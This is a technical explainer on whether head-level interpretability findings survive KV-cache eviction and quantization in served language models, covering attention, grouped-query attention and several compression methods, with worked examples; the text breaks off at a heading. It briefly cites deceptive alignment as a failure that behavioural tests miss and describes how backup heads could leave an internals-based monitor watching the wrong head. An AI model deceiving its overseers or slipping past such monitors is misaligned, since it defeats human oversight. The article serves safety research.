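# Do attention-head findings survive KV-cache eviction and compression in served language models?

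## Attention heads, the KV cache and what a head-level finding claims

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the text before it, and the model's attention heads carry information forward from earlier tokens. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how models compute their output, have traced particular functions to particular heads. Some heads continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and others copy a fact from a distant passage into the answer. A head-level finding is a claim that a given head or circuit of heads performs a given function.

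An attention head reads information about earlier tokens from a store of vectors called the key-value cache, or KV cache. Researchers usually study heads with a full cache, which keeps the vectors for every past token at the precision the model computed them in. Systems that serve models to the public may delete or round some of these vectors to save memory. The heads in a served model can therefore read different vectors from the ones they read in the study, even if the model's weights are the same.

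This bears on safety because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, behavioural tests alone do not reliably catch sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. Examining a model's internals is meant to help where those tests fall short, but it is reassuring only if the findings describe the model people use.

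### What one head computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector for each token and refines it through a stack of layers; researchers call this running state the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the stream. Leaving aside normalisation, the state after layer $\ell$ is

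$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector the token started with. Because the stream is a sum, one can ask what any single term put into it.

The attention block is itself a sum over heads. Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, write out the computation for one of them. Let $x_t$ be the vector that enters the block at position $t$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. Roughly, the query encodes what position $t$ is looking for, the key encodes what a position can be matched on, and the value is the content it hands over. The head compares the query at $t$ with the key at every position $j$ up to $t$ and turns the results into weights with a softmax:

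$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t^\top k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j' \le t} \exp\left(q_t^\top k_{j'} / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vector. The weight $\alpha_{t,j}$ measures how much the head "attends" to token $j$, and the head's output $o_t$ is the weighted average of the values. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The weights over the entries the head can read always add up to one, so the head always attends to something. The matrix $W_O$ then maps $o_t$ into the residual stream, and $W_O\, o_t$ is the head's direct contribution.

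### The cache and its size

The sums above stop at $t$ because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The key and value of a past token therefore do not change as the text grows, so the model can compute them once and keep them in a store called the KV cache. It doesn't need to store queries because it uses each one only at its own step.

*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes two phases in serving a request. In prefill, the model processes the prompt in one pass or a few and caches a key and a value for every prompt token in every layer. In decode, it generates the answer one token per step. At each step, the new query attends to the whole cache, and the model adds one entry per layer.

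The size of the cache is a product:

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens}.$$

The 2 stands for one key and one value. For the 8-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 3 family, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 layers and 8 key-value heads, and *RefineKV* (2026) gives a head dimension of 128 and a context of 128K tokens for the 3.1 version. At two bytes per number, the usual 16-bit precision, one token costs

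$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes},$$

or 128 KiB. A full context of 128K tokens (131,072 of them) costs 16 GiB. The model's weights, at the same precision, take up about as much. But the server holds one copy of the weights for everybody, whereas every conversation has its own cache.

Li and colleagues estimate that a larger, 70B model of the same design needs about 40 GiB of cache for one request of 128K tokens, and close to 1 TiB for a hundred simultaneous requests of 32K tokens. Each decode step also reads everything stored so far, so by their calculation, answering a 128K-token prompt with 32K tokens of output means moving about 1.5 petabytes of cache through the processor. These demands on memory and data transfer give operators a reason to compress the cache.

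### Grouped-query attention

The 8 key-value heads in that calculation serve 32 query heads per layer. In the original transformer design, every head had its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set. Llama 3 uses it partly to shrink the cache, according to its developers. *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) calculates 524,288 bytes per token for Vicuna-7B, four times the Llama figure. Vicuna-7B is an older model with 32 layers and the same head dimension, but it has 32 key-value heads per layer. Most open-weight models now use grouped-query attention, though the group size varies. Llama 3.1 8B has four query heads per key-value head, and Qwen2.5-7B has seven.

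Query heads share cache entries, which complicates any comparison between head-level findings and caches. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 query heads and 256 key-value heads, so each key-value head serves a group of four query heads. A head-level finding concerns one query head, because each has its own queries, attention weights and contribution to the residual stream. The cache entries, however, belong to the whole group. As Go and Park point out, the system frees an entry's memory only when the entry is dropped for every query head in the group. A policy therefore cannot save memory on one head without removing the same entry for the other three, and a head that researchers have found important shares its cache with three that may do something quite different.

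### Induction heads

The best-known head-level finding concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better as it reads more. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies heads that continue a repeated pattern. If the text runs A B C A B, a model that has picked up the repetition should predict C.

Two heads in different layers do this together. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends one position back at every token and copies information about that token into the current position, so the residual stream at C also carries the information "B came just before". In a later layer, the induction head at the second B forms a query that matches keys carrying that information. It therefore attends to C, and its output raises the probability of C as the next token. The rule works whatever A, B and C are, so Olsson and colleagues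 test for it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases are no help. They call a head an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and its output makes that token more likely (copying).

Even if a head attends to the right token, the model may not depend on it. To test for dependence, Olsson and colleagues knocked heads out, meaning they ran the model with a head removed at test time. They did this more than 50,000 times across 34 transformers. In small attention-only models, they found that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no knockouts for their full-scale models and described the evidence there as correlational.

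*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) partly fills the gap by setting the output of every induction head to zero while models learned to predict synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but lost most of its ability. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. These are still small models, and the task is artificial.

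Describing the induction circuit as a single pair of heads is also a simplification. The small model in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) had three previous-token heads feeding several induction heads, and any one of the three was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. This redundancy makes a circuit more robust to losing a head, so knockout results are harder to interpret.

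The two heads depend on cache entries at different distances. The previous-token head needs only the entry one step back, while the induction head needs the entry at C, which may be thousands of tokens back. The key in that entry must also contain the information that the previous-token head added at C.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that let a model find a fact in a long document. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test: hide a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text, then ask a question that only the needle answers. While the model generates its answer, a head scores a hit at a given step if two conditions hold. The token the model is producing belongs to the needle, and the input token with the head's largest attention weight is that same token, at its place inside the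 needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copied in this sense, then

$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 trials per model, using three sets of needles, 20 context lengths between 1K and 50K tokens, and 10 depths in the text. They called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head.

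Only 3% to 6% of the heads in each model passed the threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100; masking random heads did much less damage. Answers got worse as more of the retrieval heads were masked. In one test, the needle said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With some of the retrieval heads masked, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park, and with all of them masked, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. Masking these heads also hurt question answering over news articles, as well as step-by-step reasoning, where the model has to refer back to the question. It made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

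The score counts only literal copying, so it can miss a head that helps the model paraphrase a passage or reason from it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) adds that heads selected this way generalise poorly across domains. Which retrieval heads matter can also differ from one step to the next. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 retrieval heads were active on every needle, while weaker ones were active only on certain tokens and contexts.

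Wu and colleagues concluded from this that retrieval heads need the full KV cache, while a server might be able to discard most of what the other heads store. They left testing the second idea to others.

### Knockout and activation patching

The masking in these experiments is a knockout, or ablation, of a head's output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. They consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for later layers. A head's output may carry several kinds of information at once, and both methods remove all of them.

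Activation patching is more selective. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal states. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one state, such as the output of a single head, with the saved version from the Louvre run. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that state carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Putting a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether the state is enough to restore the behaviour. The reverse swap tests whether the behaviour needs that state.

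In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue for changing a model's states to learn what it uses, because reading a state shows only what the model represents. The two differed slightly in their example, which used the state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Decoded into words, the state gave "France" first and "Paris" third, but patching it into the Colosseum prompt changed the answer from Rome to Paris.

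Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result covers only the kind of prompts used to produce it. The same caution applies to the cache. An experiment like the Colosseum one runs single passes over short, fixed prompts, which in serving terms is only prefill, so it never tests a head that must rely on the cache entries a server has kept. The retrieval score is measured during decode, but with the full cache in memory.

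### Three meanings of "the finding still holds"

Suppose researchers have established, in research runs, that a certain head copies facts from long documents. An operator then serves the model with a compressed cache. There are three things one could mean by saying that the finding still holds:

1. *Same attention*: the head attends to the same tokens, with about the same weights.
2. *Same causal effect*: knocking out or patching the head changes the output in the same way and by about the same amount.
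3. *Same behaviour*: the model still finds the fact and reports it.

KV-cache eviction and compression don't change the model's weights, so a conditional version of the finding still holds: *if* the entry for the needle is in the cache, the head will copy from it. But people who rely on the head for monitoring or reassurance also need it to do its job on the requests that come in, which depends on whether the entry is there.

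Same attention is the easiest of the three to check and the least informative. Singh (2026) notes in *Not All Attention Is Equal* that attention patterns alone do not reliably show which algorithm a model implements. Cache compression can also change what a head contributes without changing its attention weights, because the weights depend on queries and keys, while the contribution also depends on the values, which some systems round. The retrieval score depends only on the most-attended token. A tiny shift that swaps first and second place can therefore remove a hit while barely changing the head's output, and a large change lower in the ranking can leave the score the same.

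Unchanged behaviour matters most to users, but it is the weakest evidence about what individual heads are doing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little in a normal run but take over when the head that normally does the task is disabled. In one set of experiments they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the disabled head's contribution. A model could therefore pass every retrieval test under a compressed cache while a different set of heads does the retrieving. A monitor on the original head would then be tracking a head that no longer does the retrieval, and no test of the model's answers would reveal the change.

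That leaves same causal effect, which is closest to what a head-level finding means. It is also the hardest to establish, because a head's measured effect depends on other heads. Suppose a head adds 10 units to the score of the right answer, and a backup head restores 7 of them when the first head is knocked out. In the research run, the knockout lowers the score by 3. If the server then deletes the cache entries that the backup head reads but keeps the first head's entries, the same knockout lowers the score by 10, although nothing about the first head has changed.

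## How eviction, token selection, streaming windows and quantization alter the cache

The rule a server follows determines which entries its model's cache loses. *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (2024) sorts token-level rules into five kinds: token selection, budget allocation, merging, quantization, and low-rank decomposition, which stores smaller matrices that approximate the originals. Selection removes tokens so that a head can no longer attend to them, while quantization keeps every token but makes its key and value less precise.

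Three of the best-known selection methods, StreamingLLM, H2O and SnapKV, use eviction. They permanently delete some tokens' keys and values to keep each head or layer within a budget of cache entries. KIVI quantizes the cache. Quest keeps the whole cache but limits how much of it each query reads.

### StreamingLLM: sink tokens and a recent window

The simplest way to cap the cache is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this on Llama-2-13B with a 1,024-token window and a 65,000-token book. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, was 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. A perplexity of 5 means roughly that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

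The first tokens matter because a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token in the text is useful to it. Xiao and colleagues argue that models learn to put the spare weight on the first tokens because every later position can attend to them, and call these tokens attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, the first token of a 4,096-token text often received more than half of the attention in all but the bottom two layers. The content of the sink tokens hardly matters, since perplexity was 5.60 when four line breaks replaced the book's first four tokens.

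StreamingLLM, the method they built on this, has a short rule:

1. Keep the first four tokens permanently.
2. Fill the rest of the budget with the most recent tokens.
3. When a new token arrives and the cache is full, delete the oldest token that is not a sink.
4. Number the remaining tokens by their place in the cache, not their place in the text.

The choice of four sinks was based on trials. With a cache of 4,096 entries, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 with no sink, 11.88 with one, 9.59 with four and 9.54 with eight.

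Many models encode position with rotary embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score between the two reflects how far apart they are. StreamingLLM stores keys before rotation and rotates them at each step according to their current positions in the cache. For example, if the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the model is processing token 9, these eight tokens get positions 0 to 7, with no gaps for the missing tokens. This keeps distances within the range used in training, and Xiao and colleagues ran models over 4 million tokens without a collapse.

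Renumbering keeps the distances between neighbouring recent tokens correct, so a previous-token head still attends to the token one step back. But it shrinks the distances between the sinks and all other tokens, and those distances stop growing once the cache is full. A head whose attention depends on distance from the start of the text therefore gets different information than it did in the research run.

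The window also limits how far back the model can retrieve facts. Xiao and colleagues asked a long-context version of Llama-2-7B about facts at various distances. With 2,048 entries in the cache, it answered 75% of questions correctly when the answer lay 1,840 tokens back and none when it lay 2,300 tokens back. The remaining entries could in principle have carried the fact forward, because the model computed them while it could still read some of the deleted ones. In this test, they didn't carry enough of it for the model to answer correctly.

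### H2O: running totals of attention

StreamingLLM chooses which tokens to keep regardless of what the text says. In *H2O*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) instead use attention weights to choose them. They found that in almost every layer of Meta's OPT models, over 95% of the weights were below one hundredth of the largest weight in the same row. A small set of tokens, which they named heavy hitters, received most of the attention when it was added up for each token.

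In the notation of the previous section, where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the weight that the query at position $i$ puts on token $j$, the running total of token $j$ after step $t$ is

$$A_t(j) = \sum_{i=j}^{t} \alpha_{i,j}.$$

Each head keeps its own totals. H2O gives half of the budget to the tokens with the highest totals and half to the most recent tokens. After prefill, it cuts a long prompt down to that size. During decode, every step then goes as follows:

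1. The new query attends to the entries still in the cache, and the head adds the resulting weights to their totals.
2. The new token joins the recent half, and the oldest token there loses its protection.
3. The head deletes the unprotected token with the lowest total.

H2O needs to keep both recent tokens and heavy hitters. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, OPT-30B scored 78.5 with a full cache. With a fifth of the cache, the model scored 55.8 when H2O kept only recent tokens, 67.3 with only heavy hitters, and 78.5 with both.

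An ideal eviction policy would keep the tokens the model will need later. Zhang and colleagues found that ranking tokens by the total attention they had already received worked as well as including future attention in the total, at least on their tasks, which were mostly short. They also reported that this ranking tends to keep older tokens, because more queries have had a chance to attend to them. Ranking by average attention instead made results worse.

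Heads that look things up face a deeper problem, because they may need a token that has received little attention so far. *Quest* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "A is B. C is D. A is". In a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, the token "B" got very little attention from the tokens that followed it, until the final "is" attended to it strongly because "B" was the answer. An induction head completes this same pattern, and a retrieval head faces the same situation when a question arrives long after the fact it asks about. If a head seldom attends to a token before copying it, the head adds little to the running total H2O uses to decide which tokens to keep. H2O may therefore delete the token before it is needed, and the total can't recover after that.

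### SnapKV: one vote at the end of the prompt

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SnapKV*, avoid the running totals. They looked at dialogues with prompts of over 3,000 tokens and compared the prompt tokens that drew the most attention during the answer with those that drew the most from different parts of the prompt. The last stretch of the prompt was a good guide: it attended to much the same tokens as the answer did later, and the overlap stayed high as the answer grew. So the method takes its decision once, at the end of prefill:

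1. Take the last few tokens of the prompt as an observation window. The paper uses 16 in one test.
2. For each head, add up the attention that the window's queries pay to every earlier token. The paper calls this voting.
3. Smooth the votes with a pooling step, so that a token next to a highly rated one gets a high score too.
4. In each head, keep the tokens with the highest scores, as many as the budget allows, and always keep the window itself.

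If the prompt fits within the budget, SnapKV deletes nothing. It also keeps everything the model generates, so the cache still grows during a long answer.

The pooling step is there because of how attention heads copy text. Li, Huang and colleagues point out that a model retrieves a passage by attending strongly to a few of its tokens and then copying the rest with induction heads. If the cache keeps only those few tokens, the model might retrieve the country code of a phone number but generate the wrong remaining digits. Pooling keeps the neighbouring tokens as well. This is a rare case of a head-level finding shaping a compression method, although pooling protects any short run of tokens, whether or not an induction head will read it.

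Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems*, note that SnapKV avoids H2O's bias towards old tokens but relies on a short span of recent queries. Rotary embeddings rotate each query according to its position, so only about the latest 25 queries are a useful guide to where the model is attending now. A passage that attracts no attention in one phase of a long chain of reasoning can therefore be evicted before it becomes relevant in a later phase. They describe a newer method, TriAttention, that scores entries from stable patterns in the queries and keys before rotation, without using attention weights.

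### Twelve tokens, a budget of six

An example with made-up numbers shows how differently the three rules treat the same cache. A prompt has twelve tokens, the budget is six entries, and the model will need a fact stored at position 5. In one version of the prompt, token 12 is ordinary text and the question comes in a later message; in the other, token 12 is the question. The table gives one head's attention weights.

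| Position | Total received from tokens 1–11 | Weight from token 12 if it is ordinary text | Weight from token 12 if it is the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| **5 (the fact)** | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
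| 10 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 11 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 12 | – | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Regardless of the attention weights, *StreamingLLM* keeps the four sinks (tokens 1 to 4) and the last two tokens (11 and 12). If the tokens arrive one at a time, the fact leaves the cache as soon as token 7 comes in.

*H2O* keeps the three most recent tokens (10, 11 and 12) and the three others with the highest totals, which are at positions 1, 3 and 7 in both versions. When token 12 is the question, it raises the total for the fact at position 5 from 0.3 to 0.6. The fact still ranks only fourth because the head gave it little attention earlier, so *H2O* deletes it. With a slightly larger budget, the fact would have survived.

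*SnapKV*, with an observation window of only token 12, has five places left to fill. Suppose the pooling step gives each token the highest vote among itself and its two neighbours. If token 12 is ordinary text, positions 1 and 2 score 0.40 and positions 6, 7 and 8 score 0.20, so *SnapKV* keeps these five and evicts the fact. If token 12 is the question, the weight of 0.30 on position 5 raises the scores of positions 4, 5 and 6, so *SnapKV* keeps positions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6.

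| Method | Positions kept | Fact at position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 1, 2, 3, 4, 11, 12 | deleted |
| H2O, both versions | 1, 3, 7, 10, 11, 12 | deleted |
| SnapKV, question comes later | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, 12 | deleted |
| SnapKV, question in the prompt | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 12 | kept |

Which tokens SnapKV keeps depends on the question, because the votes reflect what the end of the prompt attends to. When Li, Huang and colleagues asked different questions about the same document, different tokens came out as important. In their tests, the votes predicted the tokens used in the answer about equally well whether the question came before or after the document. The model only needs to have seen the question before SnapKV chooses which tokens to keep.

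Servers often have to compress the cache before the question arrives. One stored document may serve many users, and in a conversation the second question arrives after the server has compressed the cache for the first. *Ada-KV* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by withholding the question until compression was over. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, Llama-3.1-8B with SnapKV and 1,024 entries per head scored 47.8 on average when the question was available during compression and 37.6 when it wasn't. On RULER, which consists mainly of needle tests and their variants, SnapKV without the question scored 87.6 when it kept 80% of the cache and 44.0 when it kept 20%.

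Head-level studies usually use complete, fixed prompts that include the question from the start, which is the favourable case for SnapKV. Even if a retrieval head's target tokens stay in the cache in that case, they may be missing in the second turn of an ordinary conversation.

### "Per head" under grouped-query attention

H2O and SnapKV select cache entries separately for each head, so a retrieval head's own attention scores would protect the entries it uses. Under grouped-query attention, however, the query heads in a group share their entries. Feng and colleagues note that the original SnapKV code copied the shared entries for every query head, which gave up grouping's memory savings. Their own version keeps one copy and ranks entries by the group's average attention.

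Averaging can outvote the head that matters. Take the version of the example with the question in the prompt, and suppose that the head in the table shares its cache with three others. Those three take no notice of the question and attend as in the ordinary-text column. The average weight on the fact is then

$$\frac{0.30 + 3 \times 0.01}{4} \approx 0.08,$$

while position 7 averages $(0.04 + 3 \times 0.20)/4 = 0.16$. After pooling, positions 6, 7 and 8 beat positions 4 and 5, and SnapKV deletes the fact for the whole group. The retrieval head loses its material because of what its three neighbours attend to.

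### Unequal budgets

The methods so far give every layer and head the same budget. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PyramidKV*, change this by layer. They observed that in Llama models, attention spreads widely in the lower layers and concentrates on a few tokens in the upper ones. PyramidKV therefore gives the lower layers more entries and the upper layers fewer, then selects within each head as SnapKV does. If $m$ is the number of layers, $k^{\text{total}}$ the total number of entries to divide among them and $\beta$ a constant that sets how steep the pyramid is, the budgets of the top and bottom layers are

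$$k^{\text{top}} = \frac{k^{\text{total}}}{\beta m}, \qquad k^{\text{bottom}} = \frac{2k^{\text{total}}}{m} - k^{\text{top}},$$

and the layers in between fall on a straight line. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 20$ and an average of 128 entries per layer, the bottom layer gets about 250 entries and the top layer about 6, plus the last 8 tokens of the prompt, which every layer keeps. Whether a head can do its job thus depends partly on its layer. Small budgets can also be very harmful to tasks that need long reasoning. In *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B with PyramidKV solved 3% of a set of school mathematics problems with a maximum of 128 entries and 79% with 512.

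Ada-KV varies the budget among the heads of one layer. It pools the attention weights of all heads, picks the largest ones up to the layer's total budget, and gives each head one place in the cache for each of its weights that was picked. Heads that spread their attention therefore get more room than heads that concentrate on a few tokens. By default, Ada-KV allocates only a fifth of the budget this way and splits the rest equally, which protects a head that looks narrow during compression but will need other tokens later. On the RULER test, with the cache compressed without the question, Ada-KV's budgets raised SnapKV's score from 87.6 to 92.7 with 80% of the cache, and from 44.0 to 53.3 with 20%.

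Both methods rely on how widely attention spreads, whereas some later methods set budgets by a head's measured function.

### KIVI: rounding keys and values differently

KV quantization stores each number in fewer bits. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *KIVI*, go down to two bits, which leaves four possible levels. They divide the cache into groups of 32 numbers and round each group on its own scale. For a group $X$ and $B$ bits,

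$$Q(X) = \text{round}\left(\frac{X - z}{s}\right), \qquad X' = Q(X)\cdot s + z,$$

with $z = \min X$ and $s = (\max X - \min X)/(2^B - 1)$. The cache stores the small integers $Q(X)$ together with $z$ and $s$, and the head computes with the restored values $X'$. The largest and smallest numbers in the group come through exactly, and everything in between moves to the nearest of the evenly spaced levels. A single outlier therefore stretches the scale and spoils the precision of the rest.

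The choice of which numbers share a group therefore matters. Rounding *per token* groups numbers from one token's vector. Rounding *per channel* groups the values of one coordinate of the vector, called a channel, across many tokens.

Keys have very large values in a few fixed channels across tokens. Suppose part of a key reads −1, 0, 1, 20. Rounding per token to two bits allows only the levels −1, 6, 13 and 20, so the first three numbers all become −1. Rounding per channel instead groups the 20 with similarly large numbers from neighbouring tokens, and the small numbers with other small numbers. In Llama-2-13B, Liu and colleagues found that switching from per-token to per-channel rounding cut the relative error in the attention weights from 47.0 to 9.6.

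Values have no such channels, and rounding them per token gave a much smaller error in the attention output than rounding them per channel, 3.6 against 49.9. Per-channel rounding reproduced the stored values themselves slightly more accurately, with a relative error of 3.7 against 4.6. But a head's output is a weighted average of values, usually dominated by a few tokens. Per-token rounding gives each token its own scale, so an extreme number in an unimportant token can't make an important one less accurate, as it can with per-channel rounding.

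On a conversational question-answering test, Llama-2-13B scored 66.4 with a 16-bit cache. Rounding the cache to two bits lowered the score to 63.5 when keys were rounded per channel and values per token, and to 52.9 when both were rounded per token. When values were rounded per channel, the score fell below 3 regardless of how the keys were rounded.

KIVI also keeps recent tokens at full precision. It leaves up to 128 of the most recent values unrounded and rounds each one when it leaves that window. Per-channel rounding of keys spans several tokens, so KIVI collects 128 keys and then rounds them together. The number of unrounded keys therefore rises and falls, averaging about 64. For most of this cycle, a previous-token head reads an exact key and value, but right after a batch is rounded, even the previous token's key is rounded. An induction or retrieval head that attends to distant tokens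 reads rounded entries almost all the time.

The error figures are averages over all layers and heads, so the error for a particular head may be much lower or higher. Newer formats compress the cache less than two-bit quantization does. For example, NVIDIA offers a four-bit cache format called NVFP4.

### Quest: keeping everything, reading part of it

Eviction reduces both what the server stores and what a head reads. Quest keeps the full cache but reads only a small part of it at each step, which saves time rather than memory.

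The cache is divided into pages of, say, 16 tokens. For each page, Quest stores the smallest and the largest value that any key on the page has in each channel. When a query $q$ arrives, Quest computes an upper bound on the score that any token on the page could reach:

$$U = \sum_i \max\left(q_i m_i,\; q_i M_i\right),$$

where $m_i$ and $M_i$ are the page's minimum and maximum in channel $i$. With two channels, a query of (1, −2), minima of (−1, 0) and maxima of (2, 3), the bound is 2 + 0 = 2, so no token on that page can score above 2. Quest ranks the pages by this bound and reads only the top ones. For a context of 64K tokens and a limit of 4K, the bounds and the chosen pages together come to an eighth of the full cache.

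Tang and colleagues compared Quest with eviction on a test where the model must find a passkey in 10,000 tokens of filler. They fed in the question only after the text, one token at a time, so the eviction methods had to choose which entries to keep without seeing it. With 512 entries, H2O found the passkey in 3% of cases and StreamingLLM in 5%, while Quest found it in 99% with only 64. This order is deliberately hard on eviction, and putting the question in the prompt from the start would narrow the gap. But the order is realistic, and it isolates the effect of choosing entries again for every query, as Quest does.

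In the twelve-token example, the fact at position 5 would stay in memory whatever the earlier tokens attended to. When the question came, its query would probably give the fact's page a high bound, and the head would read it. Quest can still miss the right page because the bound combines the best channel values from different tokens, so a page with no relevant token can rank higher. A head that spreads its attention over hundreds of pages will also lose most of them at any limit. Quest isn't applied to the first two layers because attention there is too spread out to skip much.

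### What each method loses, and whether it comes back

| Method | What a head loses | When | Separate choice for each head? | Can the head get it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | All tokens between the sinks and the recent window | As each token leaves the window | No | No |
| H2O | Older tokens with low attention totals | After prefill, then one token per step | Yes | No |
| SnapKV | Prompt tokens with few votes from the end of the prompt | Once, after prefill | Yes, or per group of heads | No |
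| KIVI | Precision, but no tokens | When tokens leave the recent stretch | No, all heads follow the same rule | The token is still there, but its exact key and value are gone |
| Quest | Pages outside the current selection | At every decode step | Yes | Yes, at the next query |

When the cache is compressed affects how well a research run represents the served model. SnapKV evicts cache entries after processing the prompt, and KIVI passes exact keys and values between layers during prefill and stores the quantized ones for later. If the server processes the prompt in a single pass, every head does the same computation during prefill as it would with a full cache. An activation-patching experiment that runs only prefill on a short prompt therefore describes that part of the served model correctly, but differences begin when the model generates text.

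The "No" entries in the last column apply only while the server continues from the compressed cache. A server that still has the text can rerun prefill and rebuild every key and value, which takes the full time and memory. The head can then use them for the next token, but the tokens already generated stay the same. If the model wrote a wrong answer while the fact was missing, the rebuilt cache includes that answer.

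## Which compression methods run in deployed systems

These methods can undermine a head-level finding only on servers that use them. An operator normally runs an open-weight model in a serving engine, software that loads the weights, schedules requests and manages the cache. Three of the best known are vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Jégou and Jeblick (2026), in *KVzap*, counted more than 20 eviction methods in NVIDIA's research library and none in any of these engines, although TensorRT-LLM's documentation describes one exception. Rounding the cached values is much better established, and all three engines support it.

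### Why eviction is hard to deploy

Mao and colleagues, writing in June 2026, put the gap between papers and servers down to two features of production software.

One is FlashAttention, the GPU program that production servers use to compute attention. If $s_{t,j}$ is the scaled score between query $t$ and key $j$, a head's output is a single fraction:

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}}}.$$

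FlashAttention processes the keys and values in small tiles that fit in the GPU's fast on-chip memory. It keeps running totals of the numerator and the denominator, adds each tile's share, and discards the tile's scores. By the time the denominator is complete, the scores needed to compute each token's attention weight are gone. FlashAttention is fast because it never writes the attention weights to main memory, and a 32K-token prompt has more than 500 million of them per head.

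H2O needs the attention weights at every step to update its totals, so its reference code replaces FlashAttention with a slower computation that stores all the weights. SnapKV is easier to support because it needs only the weights from the last few queries of the prompt. With a window of 16 queries, that is about 500,000 weights per head, which a server can recompute separately.

The other obstacle is paged memory. An engine such as vLLM divides GPU memory into fixed-size blocks and can free a block only when it is completely empty. Mao and colleagues give the example of a request with 16,000 tokens in about 1,000 blocks of 16. Eviction deletes 14,400 tokens, enough to fill 900 blocks, but the remaining 1,600 are so scattered that almost every block still holds at least one, and the server frees hardly any memory.

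If the surviving 10% of tokens were spread at random, a 16-token block would be empty with probability $0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$. About 190 blocks could then be freed, so "almost every block" is a little pessimistic at that size. But the default block in vLLM now holds 64 tokens, which lowers the probability to $0.9^{64} \approx 0.001$, and probably none of the 250 blocks would be empty. In practice, surviving tokens tend to cluster, which leaves somewhat more blocks empty.

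Choosing which tokens to evict separately for each head makes memory harder to free. In *Sparse attention (e.g., H2O)*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a developer trying to add H2O points out that one block covers all the heads, so a token's slot stays occupied if any head keeps the token.

### How TriAttention avoids both obstacles

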